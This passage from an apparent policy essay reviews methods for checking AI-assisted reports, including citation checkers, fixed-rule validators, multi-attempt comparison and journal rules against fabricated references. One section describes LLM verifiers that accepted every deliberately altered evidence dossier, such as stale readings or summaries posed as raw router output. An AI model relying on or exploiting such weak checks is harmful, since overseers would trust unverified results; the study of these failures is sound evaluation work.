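*BatteryLake* presents the method as a way to measure the trade-off between errors and human effort, but it doesn't report measured error rates at different thresholds, so the example above illustrates the method without showing how much time it saves. The system also applies 26 fixed rules to the converted data, regardless of the agent's confidence. One rule rejects voltages that are implausible for the battery's chemistry, which can catch unit errors.

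### Models as checkers

A second language model can compare thousands of claims with their sources, which no official has time to do. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example of an error such a checker must detect. A sentence cites an online textbook for the claim that a Taylor series, a tool in calculus, is a finite sum. The link works and the page is about Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. Software can test the link without a language model, but detecting the contradiction requires some understanding of the text.

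That paper compared eight models as checkers by scoring them against answers from a panel of six models. A high score therefore shows that a checker agrees with other models, but not that it is right.

Comparisons with people are less encouraging. *GANDR* (2026) had two people with legal training label 148 statements that a model had sorted into four classes, from supported to miscited. The model's label matched theirs exactly in 45.8% of cases. The model and the people often agreed that the support for a statement was weak but disagreed about what was wrong with it, so the model was more useful for flagging weak support than for identifying the problem. The sample deliberately contained equal numbers from each of the four classes, so the 45.8% doesn't measure the model's accuracy on ordinary documents. The test also couldn't detect claims that the model had left out when it split the text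 into statements.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) finds that checkers still struggle to judge whether a source supports a legal claim, even when they have the right one. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that models are getting better at checking legal citations but still fall short of what courts need, partly because they can't access some databases.

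### Two verifiers that accepted everything

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) reports a more complete failure. It presents EvidenceNet, a system that decides whether agents that change a computer network's settings have achieved what the operator wanted. The system collects readings from the network's routers in a dossier, and a language model judges whether the readings support the result.

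The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. One copy contained an outdated reading, another contained a reading that a later one contradicted, and a third contained a reading from a command that nobody had authorised as a source of evidence. The fourth presented a summary as raw router output. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed all 30 dossiers three times without being told which were altered.

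Both models accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. Each model gave the same answers every time, and the two models agreed, so neither repeating the question nor getting a second opinion from the other model would have helped. A simple program with fixed rules accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

The program had an advantage because the researchers wrote it to find exactly those four defects, and it would miss any other kind. The test was also small and came from a technical field far from policy work, and stronger models might do better. Still, the test is good evidence for using a fixed rule wherever someone can state the defect precisely. If the ministry excludes trials shorter than two years, for example, a program can calculate each trial's length from its start and end dates, provided the agent extracted them correctly.

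People should decide which checks to turn into fixed rules. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four models sort requirements into those that a program can settle, such as keeping logs for 24 months, and those that need judgement, such as making an adequate disclosure. The models agreed on obvious cases but not on real regulations. Of 231 requirements taken from EU and US rules, GPT-4o classified 41 as suitable for a program, while Llama classified 145 that way.

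The four models made the same mistakes on the rules for a working AI agent. When all four classified a requirement as one a program could settle, they were right only 83% of the time. A ministry that relied on their agreement would automate some decisions that need a person. The answers Rhodes treated as correct for these rules also came from a language model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

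### Comparing several attempts

*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) got better results by giving the checker ten attempts by an agent at the same task. The model that made the attempts then checks them against the original files in two separate sessions. One session investigates the points on which the attempts differ, and the other looks for mistakes in the points on which they agree. A third session chooses the best attempt and revises it.

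In the paper's worked example, three attempts report a company's annual revenue. Two give 100 million from a draft report, one gives 120 million from the final report, and all three give the figure in dollars. The first session investigates the difference and confirms that the final report replaced the draft. The second checks the currency, although all three attempts gave the same one, and finds that the figure should be in euros. A majority vote would have given 100 million dollars instead of 120 million euros.

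Zhang, Han and colleagues tested the method on five collections of office and professional tasks. The average score rose from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Even with these gains, the scores are low enough that a person still has to check the results before anyone relies on them.

Errors shared across attempts were the main weakness. On one set of tasks, 34% of the values on which all ten Opus attempts agreed were wrong. Choosing among the attempts raised the score by 6.1 points when they disagreed, but by only 0.6 points when they gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors that remained, the checker had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

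Comparing ten attempts at the grass-strip review could help the official find omissions. If only three cite the 2016 trial, the official can see that the other seven missed it. But if all ten use the same search terms and miss the trial, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

Checking and choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and revision cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the ten attempts themselves, which add about $40 per task, based on a total of over $100,000 for about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. That is cheap compared with days of an official's time, but it saves that time only if the official can safely read less.

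### Disclosure, responsibility and checks before publication

Clients and publishers can also require authors to do more of the checking. Canada has a rule that requires bidders to declare how they intend to use AI and lets the government assess the risks at any time before or after it awards a contract, according to iAfrica.

Disclosure does not verify a report, since a supplier can truthfully declare that it used a chatbot and still deliver invented references. A declaration of intended uses can also miss the use that causes errors. In Australia, Deloitte's team used a chatbot for the citations shortly before delivering the report, long after any bid. A second declaration on delivery would have covered that use. It would not have corrected the footnotes, but the department would have known which parts to check first.

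Other rules make a named person responsible for the references. Sabine Kleinert, who oversees research integrity at the *Lancet* journals, said in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026) that authors are always responsible for the accuracy of their references. The journals reject papers with inappropriate invented citations, even papers they have already accepted, and may contact the authors' institutions if the problem is widespread.

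*人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that several Chinese journals announced stricter rules in October 2026. A history journal, *Shilin*, banned the direct use of AI-generated references that nobody has verified. An engineering journal, *Science Technology and Engineering*, will retract published papers with fabricated references and refuse all work from their authors for three to five years, or permanently. Its definition of fabrication includes two practices that looking up whether a reference exists would not catch: citing a real work for something it doesn't say to support an argument, and padding the reference list with works the author hasn't read.

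Some publishers check references themselves. When a paper arrives, the *Lancet* journals use software to flag references that don't appear in databases, and editors investigate the doubtful ones. Kleinert warned that current tools can't reliably recognise the most realistic fake references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports that ACL, a conference on language processing, checked the final versions of papers accepted for 2026 and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them. Peer reviewers had already passed those papers, so this is the best evidence that checking before publication is worth the effort. The result doesn't show how many false references the check missed.

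The evidence on penalties is weaker. NeurIPS treated invented citations as grounds for rejection, but The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that the 100 GPTZero published were in papers that had each been through at least three reviewers. Penalties can't deter much if nobody checks for invented citations.

There is also no sign yet of a general improvement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes the Columbia group's study of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. One paper in 435 contained a fabricated reference in the first three months of 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023. Those papers appeared before the newest rules, so the study can't show whether the rules work. To find out, researchers would need to compare error rates at similar journals or agencies with and without the rules.

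A public body could combine several of these methods in a contract. It could require the supplier to deliver a table that lists each claim, the passage that supports it and the person who checked it. Before paying the final instalment, the public body could look up every source with software and read 20 randomly chosen passages. In the Australian case, the supplier would have had no passage to list for the footnote that cited a nonexistent book, and the department would have had a reason to ask about the footnote before publication.
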